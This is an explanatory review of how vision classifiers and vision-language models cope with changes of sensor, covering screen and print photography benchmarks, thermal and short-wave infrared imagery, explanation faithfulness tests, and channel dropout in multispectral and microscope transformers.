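A screen is flat, so a lamp cannot cast a shadow across an object shown on it or leave one side of the object dark. The screen also emits its own light, whereas fur, wet tarmac and metal each reflect a lamp's light differently. Photographing a flat, still picture also avoids two of the main problems with photographing real animals at night, which are motion blur from a long exposure and an out-of-focus background from a wide lens opening.

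The screen reproduces an object's visible colours in red, green and blue light, but not how its surface reflects near infrared. A thermal camera would record the temperature of the screen rather than that of the object shown. Tests on infrared sensors therefore need real scenes.

Some of the same researchers addressed one of these limits in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025). They printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed the prints under six lighting arrangements, producing a dataset of 192,000 photographs called ImageNet-ES Diverse. The prints reflect light instead of emitting it, but they are still flat, and a near-infrared camera would record the ink and backing rather than the object pictured.

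### Choosing camera settings for the classifier

The same study introduced Lens, a method that photographs a scene at several camera settings and keeps the photograph with the highest classifier confidence. It does not change the classifier. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over 12 versions of networks such as ResNet-50 and CLIP.

| Choice of setting | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES Diverse) |
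|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Best single setting, chosen afterwards | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen afterwards | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens did far better than automatic exposure in both tests, but on prints it was hardly better than one well-chosen fixed setting. The last row exaggerates what a perfect method could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if any of 27 attempts succeeds. Random guessing among 200 classes would score about 13% by that measure.

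Lens takes 2.41 seconds to try all 27 camera settings. Restricting it to 18 fast settings cut this to 0.16 seconds and barely changed ResNet-18's accuracy on images shown on a screen (73.7%, compared with 73.8%). But ResNet-18's accuracy on printed images fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because dimmer scenes need longer exposures.

On the screen pictures, confidence was a better guide than four detectors of unfamiliar input, by an average of 20.7 points. But Lens can still choose a photograph that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence, and it cannot restore a cue that the sensor never records, such as the colour of a fox at night.

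Im, Lee and colleagues (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025) tried to reduce the dependence on confidence. Their method selects several photographs that produce internal responses in the model closest to those for ordinary pictures, then takes a vote among the model's predictions for them. CLIP's accuracy on the screen pictures was 49.0% with automatic exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with the new method. On prints, it was 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Simulating different exposures in software generally did not improve accuracy, as expected if the original photograph has already lost the information.

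These methods suit still scenes, because an animal may move between shots. *ADEPT* (Kim, Yang and Kim, 2026) adapted the idea to a moving robot that estimates distances from a single camera. The system learns from recent images which exposure to use next, and its average error was 14.6% lower than with the camera's automatic exposure. *JOCA* (2025) also optimises the camera's hardware together with its exposure control, but only in simulation.

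A re-test in November 2026 casts doubt on how much of Lens's advantage is general. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four new setups. They also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, for the same 12 network versions.

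| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs of the 20 prints | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Four scale models | 62.5 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

Lens lost its advantage in every new setup. Just enlarging the print raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points, more than the gain Lens had achieved in the original photographs. Those photographs were darker and blurrier than the new ones. The camera may have set its exposure for the whole frame, including a large area of white page, which left the small picture too dark. Yuan and colleagues couldn't confirm this without the uncropped originals.

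The re-test is small, and it did not repeat the experiment with a screen. The scale models cover only 12 combinations of object and lighting, and their 97.9% comes from choosing among 288 settings and accepting any of 118 dog breeds as "dog". Better exposure may still help classifiers, but the evidence for using confidence to choose the exposure now depends heavily on one laboratory's setup.

### A test protocol

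A sound test of a classifier on a new camera needs the following steps.

1. List the classes that matter and everything that differs between the training camera and the new one, including bands, resolution, processing, compression and lighting. This determines which cues might be missing.

2. Photograph the same real objects with both cameras, from the same position and in the same conditions. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, collected 730 such pairs with smartphones and older digital cameras. They also found that networks store traces of the camera that took a picture, and that these traces can help or harm classification if they are correlated with the class. Every class therefore needs pictures from both cameras.

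3. Take repeated shots with each camera. Cidon and colleagues found that two photographs taken a second apart on the same phone could get different answers, so some disagreement between cameras is ordinary variation.

4. Use the exposure control, framing and processing that the working system will use, and record them. Keep the uncropped files. If engineers choose the settings by accuracy, they should do so on separate objects from those in the final test.

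5. To estimate the avoidable loss, train a second classifier on labelled images from the new camera, as in the greyscale control, and test both on objects that neither has encountered.

6. Report accuracy and calibration for each class and lighting condition, with the share of pairs that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

7. Use simulated damage to look for causes. Alter one property at a time, measure the strength of each change, and check whether the simulation reproduces the errors on the real photographs.

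8. Count objects, not photographs, when calculating the margin of error. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points with 1,000 objects but about 18 points with 20, however many settings the camera tries on each. Then repeat the test in a second place with a different arrangement of camera and lights.

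## Models trained on visible light and tested on infrared images

A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected light, so cues that a classifier learned from photographs can mislead it. A short-wave infrared image differs less from a photograph because it still records mostly reflected radiation, at wavelengths longer than the near infrared that night-vision cameras use. Models trained on photographs often lose accuracy on both kinds of image, but much of the loss seems avoidable because the outlines of people and vehicles usually remain visible.

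### What a thermal image shows of a person and a car

Thermal cameras usually show warmer surfaces as brighter, although many can also show them as darker. On a cold night, a person's face and hands are usually the brightest parts. Clothing looks dimmer because its outer surface is closer to the temperature of the air. A printed pattern disappears if the ink is as warm as the cloth around it. Glasses look like dark patches because ordinary glass blocks thermal infrared and the lenses are cooler than the face.

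A car parked since the previous evening has cooled to roughly the temperature of its surroundings. Under a clear sky, its roof can be colder than the road and therefore look darker in an infrared image, whatever the colour of the paint. A car that has just been driven has a warm bonnet and tyres. Wheel rims and exhaust pipes stand out particularly well, according to Laser Focus World's *How thermal imaging can improve autonomous driving sensory systems*. Two cars of the same model can therefore have the same outline but very different patterns of light and dark.

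Several cues that work in photographs are missing or misleading in infrared images. Car windows hide the seats and the driver. Headlights and red tail lights, conspicuous in night photographs, may hardly show. On a sunny day, a car keeps the road beneath it cool, and the cool patch can remain visible for a while after the car has left.

Brightness is probably the most troublesome of these cues, because its meaning can reverse. Suppose a classifier has learned that pedestrians are usually darker than the pavement, and adds this amount to the score for "person":

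−0.05 × (brightness of the object − brightness of the background)

A pedestrian with a brightness of 80 against pavement with a brightness of 140 adds 3 to the score. In a thermal image, the same pedestrian might have a brightness of 200 against a background of 90, which subtracts 5.5. With no contrast, the cue would have added nothing, so reversing the contrast does more harm here than removing it.

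A better-trained classifier would avoid that error, but some thermal images lack the information a classifier needs. *Semantic Segmentation for Thermal Images* (2022) lists low resolution, low contrast and thermal crossover among the difficulties. Thermal crossover happens when an object and its background reach the same temperature, for example as they warm at different rates after sunrise. The object's outline then fades or disappears from the image, whichever classifier is used.

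### Short-wave infrared in rain and fog

Buhrmester, Grosselfinger and colleagues (2019), in *Augmentation techniques for video surveillance in the visible and thermal spectral range*, considered a surveillance system with a thermal camera that runs day and night and an ordinary camera that runs only by day. Thermal training images are scarce, so the operator would like to train on photographs as well. The researchers noted a lack of clear evidence on how much heat, shape and colour each affect accuracy, so they trained a CNN on ThermalWorld, a collection of visible and thermal pictures of people, vehicles, buildings and pets, and compared the effects of different alterations to the training pictures.

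Testing a model on a new sensor without retraining measures more directly what carries over. Mehra, Riffard and colleagues (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation in harsh weather conditions*, did this with object detectors, which locate and name objects in a picture. They pointed one visible-light camera and two short-wave infrared cameras at the same scene in a chamber that produces artificial rain and fog. The infrared cameras used different sensor materials and recorded wavelengths from about 800 or 900 to 1,700 nanometres.

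The scene contained one person and one car. The table gives the percentage of their appearances, across all frames, that YOLOv8, a widely used detector trained on photographs, found and labelled correctly. "Adjusted" means the researchers clipped extreme pixel values and stretched the rest to increase contrast.

| Camera | Clear, 26 frames | Rain, 125 frames | Fog, 87 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 100 | 59 |
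| Infrared, quantum-dot sensor | 94 | 90 | 57 |
| The same, adjusted | 100 | 98 | 58 |
| Infrared, indium gallium arsenide sensor | 96 | 61 | 45 |
| The same, adjusted | 98 | 77 | 63 |

YOLOv8 worked well on infrared images taken in clear weather, as expected for a sensor that still records reflected radiation. Improving the images' contrast recovered some of the lost performance without retraining. In one clear-weather image, YOLOv8 labelled a car as a truck, and improving the contrast corrected the mistake.

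Mehra and colleagues conclude that short-wave infrared improves detection in harsh weather, but these figures give only limited support for that. The visible camera did best in the rain. In fog, one infrared camera did slightly better, but only after the contrast adjustment, which the visible pictures did not receive. A second detector, Grounded SAM, found more of the objects in the quantum-dot camera's fog pictures even without adjustment (67%, compared with 57% for the visible camera), but it also made 98 false detections, compared with 4 for the visible camera. The researchers' plots of how accurately the detectors traced the objects support the conclusion more strongly, since the infrared cameras remained usable for longer as the fog thickened.

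The 238 frames all show the same person and the same car, so they are weak evidence about other people and vehicles. The comparison leaves out a third model, trained on street scenes, because its results on the infrared images were too inconsistent. The remaining models may therefore make visible-light training seem to carry over better than it does.

### From photographs to thermal images

The losses are larger for thermal images. Ermachenkova, Malashin and Boiko (2023), in *Neural network training for thermal image classification based on visible spectrum images*, used a public collection of driving scenes filmed simultaneously with visible-light and thermal cameras. They cropped people, cars, traffic lights and signs from the frames, skipping any that were partly hidden, and trained a small CNN, ResNet-18, on the daytime photographs. It correctly classified 97.9% of new photographs and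 66.5% of about 61,000 thermal images.

They then altered the training photographs to make them more like thermal images, still without using any thermal images for training. Each row of the table adds an alteration to those above it. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Alterations to the training photographs | Visible | Thermal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 66.5 |
| Small patches erased | 98.3 | 67.8 |
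| Contrast and brightness varied | 97.7 | 70.1 |
| Half the pictures turned into negatives | 97.4 | 89.7 |
| Edges sharpened | 97.2 | 90.6 |
| A varied mix of other alterations | 97.5 | 92.1 |

Turning half the training pictures into negatives raised accuracy on thermal images by almost 20 percentage points, far more than any other step. A negative swaps light and dark, so a classifier trained on both versions can no longer rely on a car's tyres being dark or the sky behind a sign being bright. In the pedestrian example, the useful weight would move towards zero. The negative of a colour picture also replaces each colour with its opposite, so part of the gain may come from the classifier relying less on colour.

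Random cropping had the opposite effect. Thermal accuracy was 82.8% with it and 90.5% without it, although accuracy on photographs differed by only 0.2 points. This fits Hermann and colleagues' earlier finding that small crops encourage a CNN to rely on texture. Ermachenkova and colleagues suggest that visible and thermal images resemble each other more in general outline than in detail, and a small crop removes much of the outline.

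In most of these experiments, accuracy on photographs stayed within half a point of 98%, so it could not be used to predict accuracy on thermal images. A network trained on only 100 daytime photographs, altered in various ways, was less accurate on photographs (88.2%) but reached 75.9% on thermal images, 9 points higher than the network trained on all the unaltered daytime photographs.

A larger network, first trained to classify ImageNet photographs, achieved the highest accuracy, 94.0%. The thermal images must therefore contain enough information for at least that accuracy, and most of the original loss was avoidable. In *Visible to Infrared Transfer Learning as a Paradigm*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2020) similarly found that training object detectors on photographs before infrared images significantly improved detection on two infrared collections.

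The switch from visible to thermal images was not the only difference that could explain the fall from 97.9% to 66.5%. The two cameras filmed the same scenes, but the thermal objects averaged only 28 by 32 pixels, compared with 66 by 74 for the visible ones. The thermal images also included night scenes, while the visible images were all taken in daytime. The researchers compared their alterations on the same thermal images that they used to report the results, so the best scores are probably slightly too high.

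The mix of classes can also differ between visible-light and thermal datasets. *Self-training Guided Adversarial Domain Adaptation For Thermal Imagery* (2021) uses photographs of bicycles, cars and people from one collection and thermal images of the same three classes from another. People make up 83% of the photographs but only 35% of the thermal images. A classifier that had learned to favour "person" in doubtful cases would make more mistakes on the thermal collection even if both cameras had recorded the same cues. Reporting accuracy for each class would help reveal this problem.

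### When infrared withstands noise better

Models trained on visible light do poorly on thermal images, but that doesn't mean thermal images are generally easier to degrade. In *AVID*, Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026) compared visible and thermal video of distant birds and drones, most only 8 to 16 pixels across. They simulated seven kinds of damage and measured how well the two classes could still be separated in each sensor's images.

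Their measure does not involve a classifier trained on photographs. They converted each bird or drone to a greyscale picture of 24 by 24 pixels and summarised it in eight numbers. The rules for producing those numbers came from undamaged pictures taken by the same sensor, so neither sensor was at a disadvantage for being unfamiliar. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the numbers for each class and calculated *D*, the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when the distributions overlap less. If birds and drones are equally common and the fitted distributions are correct, the error rate of the best possible classifier using these numbers is at most

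½*e*^(−*D*).

When the distributions are identical, *D* is zero and the limit is 50%. A *D* of 1.2 gives a limit of about 15%. The table shows this limit, in per cent, for undamaged pictures and for the strongest level of each kind of damage.

| Damage | Visible | Thermal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Speckle noise | 37.5 | 22.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 32.9 | 19.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 32.1 | 18.9 |
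| Uneven illumination | 30.4 | 24.5 |
| Camera instability | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Motion blur | 22.2 | 21.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 18.6 | 20.4 |

Birds were slightly harder to tell from drones in thermal images than in visible-light images before noise was added, but much easier after any of the three kinds of noise. Blur affected both types of image about equally.

The simulated noise was a bigger change for the visible camera than for the thermal one. Raghavan and colleagues estimate that the undamaged thermal pictures were already about twice as noisy as the visible ones. The weakest level of Gaussian noise was about 17 times the existing noise in the visible pictures but only 8 times that in the thermal ones. A test that increased each camera's own noise by the same factor might show a smaller difference between them. The limits apply only to the eight-number summaries, and a trained detector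 could use other information or fail to find the object.

### Vision-language models and pairs of images

Vision-language models can answer questions about temperature as well as name objects, so they can make new kinds of error. The newest models in the following tests are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 4, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

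*RGB-Th-Bench* (Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen, 2025) tested 19 models on 29 scenes, mostly of homes and industrial equipment. Each scene had a photograph, a thermal image and 56 yes-or-no questions. Half the questions were about the photograph alone, such as whether two tanks are connected. For the other half, the models received both images and had to compare temperatures, match the two views or look for faults such as overheating.

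GPT-4o, the best model on the photographs, answered 84.1% of the questions about them correctly but only 60.9% of the questions about pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model on the pairs, scored 75.6% on the photographs and 67.3% on the pairs. Eighteen of the 19 models did worse on the pairs. The exception, Chameleon-7B, scored below 50% on both sets of questions because it often failed to answer yes or no.

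These gaps don't measure the loss from switching to a thermal camera, because the questions in the two halves are about different things. The models could also use the photograph for every question about heat. To tell which of two pipes is hotter, a model has to find both pipes, match them between images and interpret the colours, and any of these steps could cause an error.

Moshtaghi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which gives credit only when a model correctly answers all four questions about the same skill in the same scene. GPT-4o scored 56.2% on photographs and 13.8% on pairs. The strict score for pairs adds little to the ordinary one, because a model that was right 60.9% of the time with independent errors would get all four right 14% of the time. Some individual mistakes are more revealing. For one scene, GPT-4o agreed that each of three different colour sequences correctly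 ran from cold to hot, although only one could be right.

Adding a component for thermal images can help. In *Thermo-VL*, Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) extended the model Molmo-7B without changing its existing weights. They trained a second image encoder by hiding 75% of each infrared image and having the network reconstruct the hidden part. Another component used the question and the photograph to set how much thermal information to add to each part of the image. During this stage of training, they also covered 10% of each photograph to make the model rely on it less.

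On the RGB-Th-Bench questions about pairs, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 69.2%, while accuracy on photographs alone stayed at 77.3%. Thushara and colleagues also wrote a larger test of about 15,000 questions. The next table gives the percentage accuracy on it.

| Model | Photograph only | Thermal image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 88.7 | 81.2 | 75.8 |
| Thermo-VL | 88.7 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
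| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.0 | 86.3 | 76.3 |

The new component improved answers about pairs by 13 points but answers about thermal images alone by only 1 point. It seems to have helped the model combine the two images more than interpret the thermal one. Qwen2.5-VL, which lacks this component, did better on thermal images alone. Practice with the format may also explain part of the gain on pairs, because Thermo-VL was trained on pairs with questions, while the other models received two images without special preparation. Thermo-VL's makers used AI models to write the training and test questions, although they checked the test questions by hand.

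### Recognising a thermal image and reading its temperatures

The ThermEval test by Shrivastava and colleagues separates recognising a thermal image from understanding it. It has about 55,000 questions in seven tasks, and the researchers used it to test 25 models. The easiest task is to classify an image as thermal or visible, and most recent models were right at least 95% of the time.

The second task repeats this after recolouring the thermal images with several scales, such as one that runs from green to yellow, without changing the underlying measurements. Most recent models still recognised them, but LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 68% to 44% on one collection and from 63% to 29% on another. Unusual colour scales caused more errors than common ones, which suggests that some models recognise thermal images partly by their typical colours.

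Models that give the same answer to every image can get misleading scores on these tasks. All the images in the second task are thermal, so a model that always answers "thermal" scores 100%. BLIP-2, which gave that answer to nearly everything, scored over 90% on the recoloured images but did no better than guessing on the first task. Three models designed for reading charts showed the opposite bias, scoring 50% on the first task and almost zero on the second.

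Some failures also depended on the wording of the question. In a separate comparison of prompts, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 61% of the recoloured images from one collection. Adding a short description of what thermal images look like to the prompt raised this to 98%. Similar descriptions helped little or not at all when the models had to compare or estimate temperatures.

For those harder tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues photographed 35 volunteers with a thermal camera that recorded the temperature at each pixel. In one task, models had to identify which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest. In another, they had to estimate the temperature of a marked point or a body part. The researchers also fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-VL, on thermal tasks like these. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average error in degrees Celsius.

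| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL after training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two people, accuracy | 57 | 74 | 44 | 58 | 84 |
| Ranking parts of one body, accuracy | 63 | 61 | 32 | 56 | 54 |
| Marked point, error | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Part of the body, error | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on the comparison of two people. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat guessing by about a fifth as much as humans did, and Gemini 3 Pro by about 70% as much. This improvement in a newer general-purpose model suggests that the images contained information that the older one did not use.

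Further training roughly halved Qwen2.5-VL's errors in estimating temperature and made it more accurate than people at three of the four tasks in the table. It also reduced the average error in counting people in one collection of street scenes from 3.6 to 1.9, close to the human error of 1.7. But the trained model was only slightly better than guessing when comparing two people. Shrivastava and colleagues call the gains "marginal" in their abstract and "substantial" in their results. "Substantial" is more accurate for most of the tasks, although they rightly add that an error of 1 or 2 degrees is too large for detecting a fever.

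Two models, MiniCPM and the smaller InternVL 3, sometimes gave the same temperature, such as 37°C, regardless of the image. A model can learn from text alone that 37°C is a typical temperature inside the body, but the surface of a nose or a shirt is usually cooler.

A model could estimate the temperature of body parts accurately without reading the image, because human skin varies little in temperature indoors. ChartGemma, one of the chart-reading models, was wrong by an average of 13.7 degrees when asked for the temperature at given coordinates. Yet its average error for parts of the body, photographed at three fixed distances, was 1.0 to 1.2 degrees, slightly better than people's. Guessing plausible temperatures would explain both results. Guessing would be less effective in a test that used objects whose temperatures vary more, such as mugs of hot and cold water.

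### Correct answers with doubtful explanations

A model can also name the right object in a thermal image for a reason that doesn't apply to thermal images. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, using 680 multiple-choice questions about 499 infrared images. They asked each of 11 models for an answer, an explanation and a list of evidence that included the object and region it had used and the heat pattern it had found there.

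Two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the explanations. An explanation passed if it met all these conditions:

- Its evidence was specific enough, scoring at least 2 out of 3 for identifying an object, a region and a heat pattern.
- It did not use a visible-light cue, such as colour or surface texture, to support a conclusion about heat.
- For questions specifically about heat, it scored at least 2 out of 3 for its use of thermal evidence.

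On average across the models, 37% of correct answers had explanations that failed. This average gives every model equal weight, including weak ones with few correct answers. Pooling all the correct answers gives about 33%. The failure rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.5 to 88% for InternVL3-1B, a much smaller model.

Both judges were among the 11 models tested, so they assessed their own explanations as well as those of other models. Requiring them to agree on whether an explanation passed reduces the risk of favouritism, but they may share preferences. Huang and colleagues compared the judges' combined decisions with human ones on 48 explanations. Agreement was between 0.80 and 0.89, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but 48 explanations is a small sample for 11 models and ten types of question.

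An explanation can be reasonable even if the judges failed it. Questions about the general scene had the highest failure rate, 49%, while questions about understanding thermal features had the lowest, 13%. A model can often identify a street or a building from its layout, and shape is a legitimate cue in a thermal image, but the judges could still fail an explanation based on these cues for saying too little about heat. An explanation based on the colour of a car's paint is a more serious failure, because the image contains no information about that colour.

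#### Replacing the thermal image

In another test, the researchers used software to convert each infrared image into something resembling an ordinary photograph, and gave the models only the converted version. The average score for using thermal evidence fell from 1.44 to 0.75 out of 3, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.6% to 70.0%. Huang and colleagues call this an erosion of thermal grounding. But describing visible features is a reasonable response to a picture that resembles a photograph, so the lower score does not show that the models' explanations became less honest or less accurate.

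Although average accuracy changed little, all five of the Gemini and GPT models became less accurate, by 2 to 6 percentage points, while five of the six smaller open models stayed about the same or improved. The stronger models may have been using information in the infrared images that the conversion removed or distorted, whereas the others may have relied mainly on outlines and layout, which the conversion preserved.

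#### Why an explanation may not give the real cause

A vision-language model generates both its answer and its explanation as text. Training can make the explanation plausible without making it faithful to how the model computed the answer. A model might recognise a person by outline but mention body heat because explanations of thermal images usually do. It might also use a heat pattern but describe it badly.

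Huang and colleagues propose a remedy that generates a critique of an explanation, prompts for a revised version and keeps the better one, while holding the answer fixed. In a test on 200 questions with four small models, it raised the share of correct answers with passing explanations from 88% to 94%. In one example, a model correctly chose the nose as the coldest part of a face, but explained that infrared light penetrates colder skin more. The revised explanation was instead that the nose looked darker than the forehead, cheeks and ears.

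The second explanation describes the physics better, but the model had already given its answer, so the explanation cannot have caused it. A reader who saw only the revised version could not know this. Better explanations may help people check an answer against the image, but they don't show that the model would answer correctly if the heat pattern changed.

Changing the image gives more direct evidence of what causes a model's answer. For example, a researcher could lower the recorded temperature of the forehead until it was colder than the nose, without changing the outlines, and ask the same question again. A model that still answered "nose" would be relying on something other than the temperatures in the image, even if its explanation was convincing.

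## Removing bands from satellite and microscope images

Satellite and microscope images often have far more than three channels, and each records a single signal, such as one band of infrared light or one dye. Researchers can remove these channels one at a time, test every combination of the rest, and train a new classifier on any subset for comparison.

Collections of satellite or microscope images rarely have the same channels. Satellites carry different instruments. So2Sat, a collection of images from 42 cities, combines eight radar channels from Sentinel-1 with ten bands from Sentinel-2. Laboratories stain cells with fluorescent dyes that each attach to one part of the cell, such as the nucleus or the mitochondria. Different experiments use different dyes, and new dyes keep appearing. Channels can also fail during use. *Robust Multispectral Semantic Segmentation under Missing or Full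 Modalities* (Ulku, Akagündüz and Tanrıöver, 2026) mentions a hardware fault on the Landsat-7 satellite that leaves gaps in its images, and dense cloud that hides the ground from other satellites.

### Separate patches for each channel

In a standard vision transformer, the list of numbers for each patch, called a token, combines all the channels, so losing one channel changes every token. Bao, Sivanandan and Karaletsos (2023), in *Channel Vision Transformers*, proposed a design called ChannelViT that keeps the channels apart for longer:

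1. It cuts each channel into patches separately. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so eight channels produce 1,568 tokens instead of 196.
2. It multiplies every patch by the same grid of weights, *W*, whichever channel the patch came from.
3. It adds two learned lists of numbers, called embeddings. One identifies the patch's position and the other its channel.
4. Attention then mixes information between all the tokens, across both positions and channels. An extra token collects a summary, from which the last layer calculates the class scores.

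For patch *n* of channel *c*, the token is therefore

*W* × patch(*c*, *n*) + position(*n*) + channel(*c*).

If a channel is missing, the operator can leave out its tokens instead of filling the channel with a constant. But giving each channel its own tokens requires more computation. Attention compares every token with every other, so eight channels require 64 times as many comparisons as one. Training on cell images took about 12 hours, compared with 3 for a standard vision transformer.

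### Choosing which channels to drop in training

Separate tokens for each channel let the network run when a channel is missing, but its weights may still depend on having them all. Bao and colleagues therefore removed channels during training, using a method called hierarchical channel sampling. At each training step, the method chooses uniformly at random how many channels to keep, from one to all of them, and then chooses uniformly at random which ones.

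The usual form of channel dropout keeps or removes each channel independently. The table shows how often each method would keep a given number of channels out of eight.

| Channels kept | Hierarchical sampling | Each dropped with 50% chance | Each dropped with 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 33.6% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 29.4% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 4.6% |
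| 2 | 12.5% | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Dropping each channel independently with a 50% chance makes all subsets equally likely, but only one subset contains all eight channels, so the network hardly ever trains on complete images. A 20% chance lets it train on complete images more often but almost never leaves only one or two channels. In Bao and colleagues' tests on cell images, networks trained with independent dropout tended to do best with the numbers of channels they had trained on most often. A standard vision transformer trained with hierarchical sampling did better at every number of channels than its counterparts trained with independent dropout.

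Hierarchical sampling minimises the average error over subsets of channels, whereas minimax training minimises the worst error. Bao and colleagues argue that the worst errors usually come from subsets with very few channels, and that concentrating on these would neglect the rest.

The experiment on ImageNet photographs includes a network trained only on the remaining channel, a control that many colour experiments lack. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

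| Network and training | All three channels | Red only | Green only | Blue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, always three channels | 71.5 | 29.4 | 33.8 | 21.2 |
| Standard, hierarchical sampling | 73.0 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| ChannelViT, hierarchical sampling | 74.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| Standard, trained on that channel alone | – | 70.0 | 70.6 | 69.5 |

The standard network lost 42 percentage points of accuracy when given only the red channel. A network trained on red alone reached 70.0%, so missing information accounted for about 1.5 points of the loss, and the other 41 or so were avoidable. Hierarchical sampling recovered nearly all of the avoidable loss and slightly improved accuracy on complete photographs. This is an easy case, though, because the red, green and blue versions of a photograph are very similar.

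### Cell images with eight channels down to one

JUMP-CP, a collection of microscope images, is a harder test. Each image shows a cell in five fluorescence channels and three brightfield channels, which record ordinary light passing through the sample. The classifier has to identify which of 160 treatments the cell received. (Later studies count untreated cells as another class.)

Bao and colleagues tested their networks on every combination of channels. Without hierarchical sampling during training, removing one channel lowered the standard transformer's average accuracy from 52.1% to 5.9%, and ChannelViT's from 66.2% to 41.0%. With it, the standard transformer fell only from 56.9% to 49.4%, and ChannelViT from 68.1% to 61.0%. Sampling and ChannelViT's design both improved accuracy when a channel was missing, but sampling improved it more.

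Several later models start from ChannelViT's separate patches:

- DiChaViT (2024) favours dissimilar channels when it draws a subset, and trains the channel embeddings to differ from one another.
- IC-ViT, from Lian, Lindblad and colleagues (2025), in *Isolated Channel Vision Transformers*, first trains without labels on one randomly chosen channel per image, then trains on labelled images with several channels.
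- ChA-MAEViT (2025) learns to reconstruct hidden parts of the image as well as to classify it. It also has a few extra "memory" tokens to store information about the channels.
- MuCa-ViT, from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Channel Semantics in Vision Transformers via Token Decorrelation and Composition-Aware Modulation*, builds on ChA-MAEViT. It discourages the summary and memory tokens from storing the same information, and adjusts how it processes patches according to which channels are present.
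- ChanSFormer, from Zhang, Sivanandan and Samaras (2026), in *ChanSFormer*, does without channel embeddings. It alternates between comparing channels at the same position and comparing positions within the same channel.

The table gives their accuracy on JUMP-CP, in per cent, averaged over all combinations with the same number of channels.

| Channels | Combinations | ChannelViT | DiChaViT | ChanSFormer | IC-ViT | ChA-MAEViT | MuCa-ViT |
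|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 83.4 | 90.7 | 95.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 65.6 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 89.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 53.5 | 54.5 | 57.3 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 56 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 70 | 37.4 | 38.0 | 39.5 | 52.6 | 50.9 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 56 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 28 | 23.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
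| 1 | 8 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 21.5 |

Accuracy varies widely around these averages, depending on which channel is missing. With seven channels, DiChaViT's accuracy has a standard deviation of 9.3 points across the eight combinations, which measures variation between missing channels, not between repeated training runs. A deviation of this size could arise if losing one particular channel lowered accuracy by about 32 points and losing any other lowered it by about 4. It could also arise if losing either of two important channels lowered accuracy by about 23 points and losing any of the other six lowered it by about 2. An operator who knows which stain is likely to fail needs the result for that stain, because the average could be far above the accuracy without it, or below it.

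For most of the models, the spread is widest with four or five channels, at 12 to 14 points. It falls to about 2 points with one channel, because no channel is much use alone.

### Why the better models lose their advantage

MuCa-ViT is 26 percentage points more accurate than DiChaViT with all eight channels, 18 points with four and less than 1 point with one. The gap narrows partly because all the models approach the same minimum accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, several networks that learned nothing useful about JUMP-CP scored between 19.5% and 19.7%. That is probably the share of images in the most common class, which a network could match by always choosing that class. If so, the single-channel results of about 21% are hardly better than those of a network that ignores the image.

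Better models also seem to gain much of their advantage from combining channels, which they can't do when given only one. For example, a treatment might change the mitochondria in a way that is informative only alongside the state of the nucleus. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their network that processed each channel separately and combined the results only at the end. Its accuracy on all eight channels was 41.6%, compared with 73.5% for the full design.

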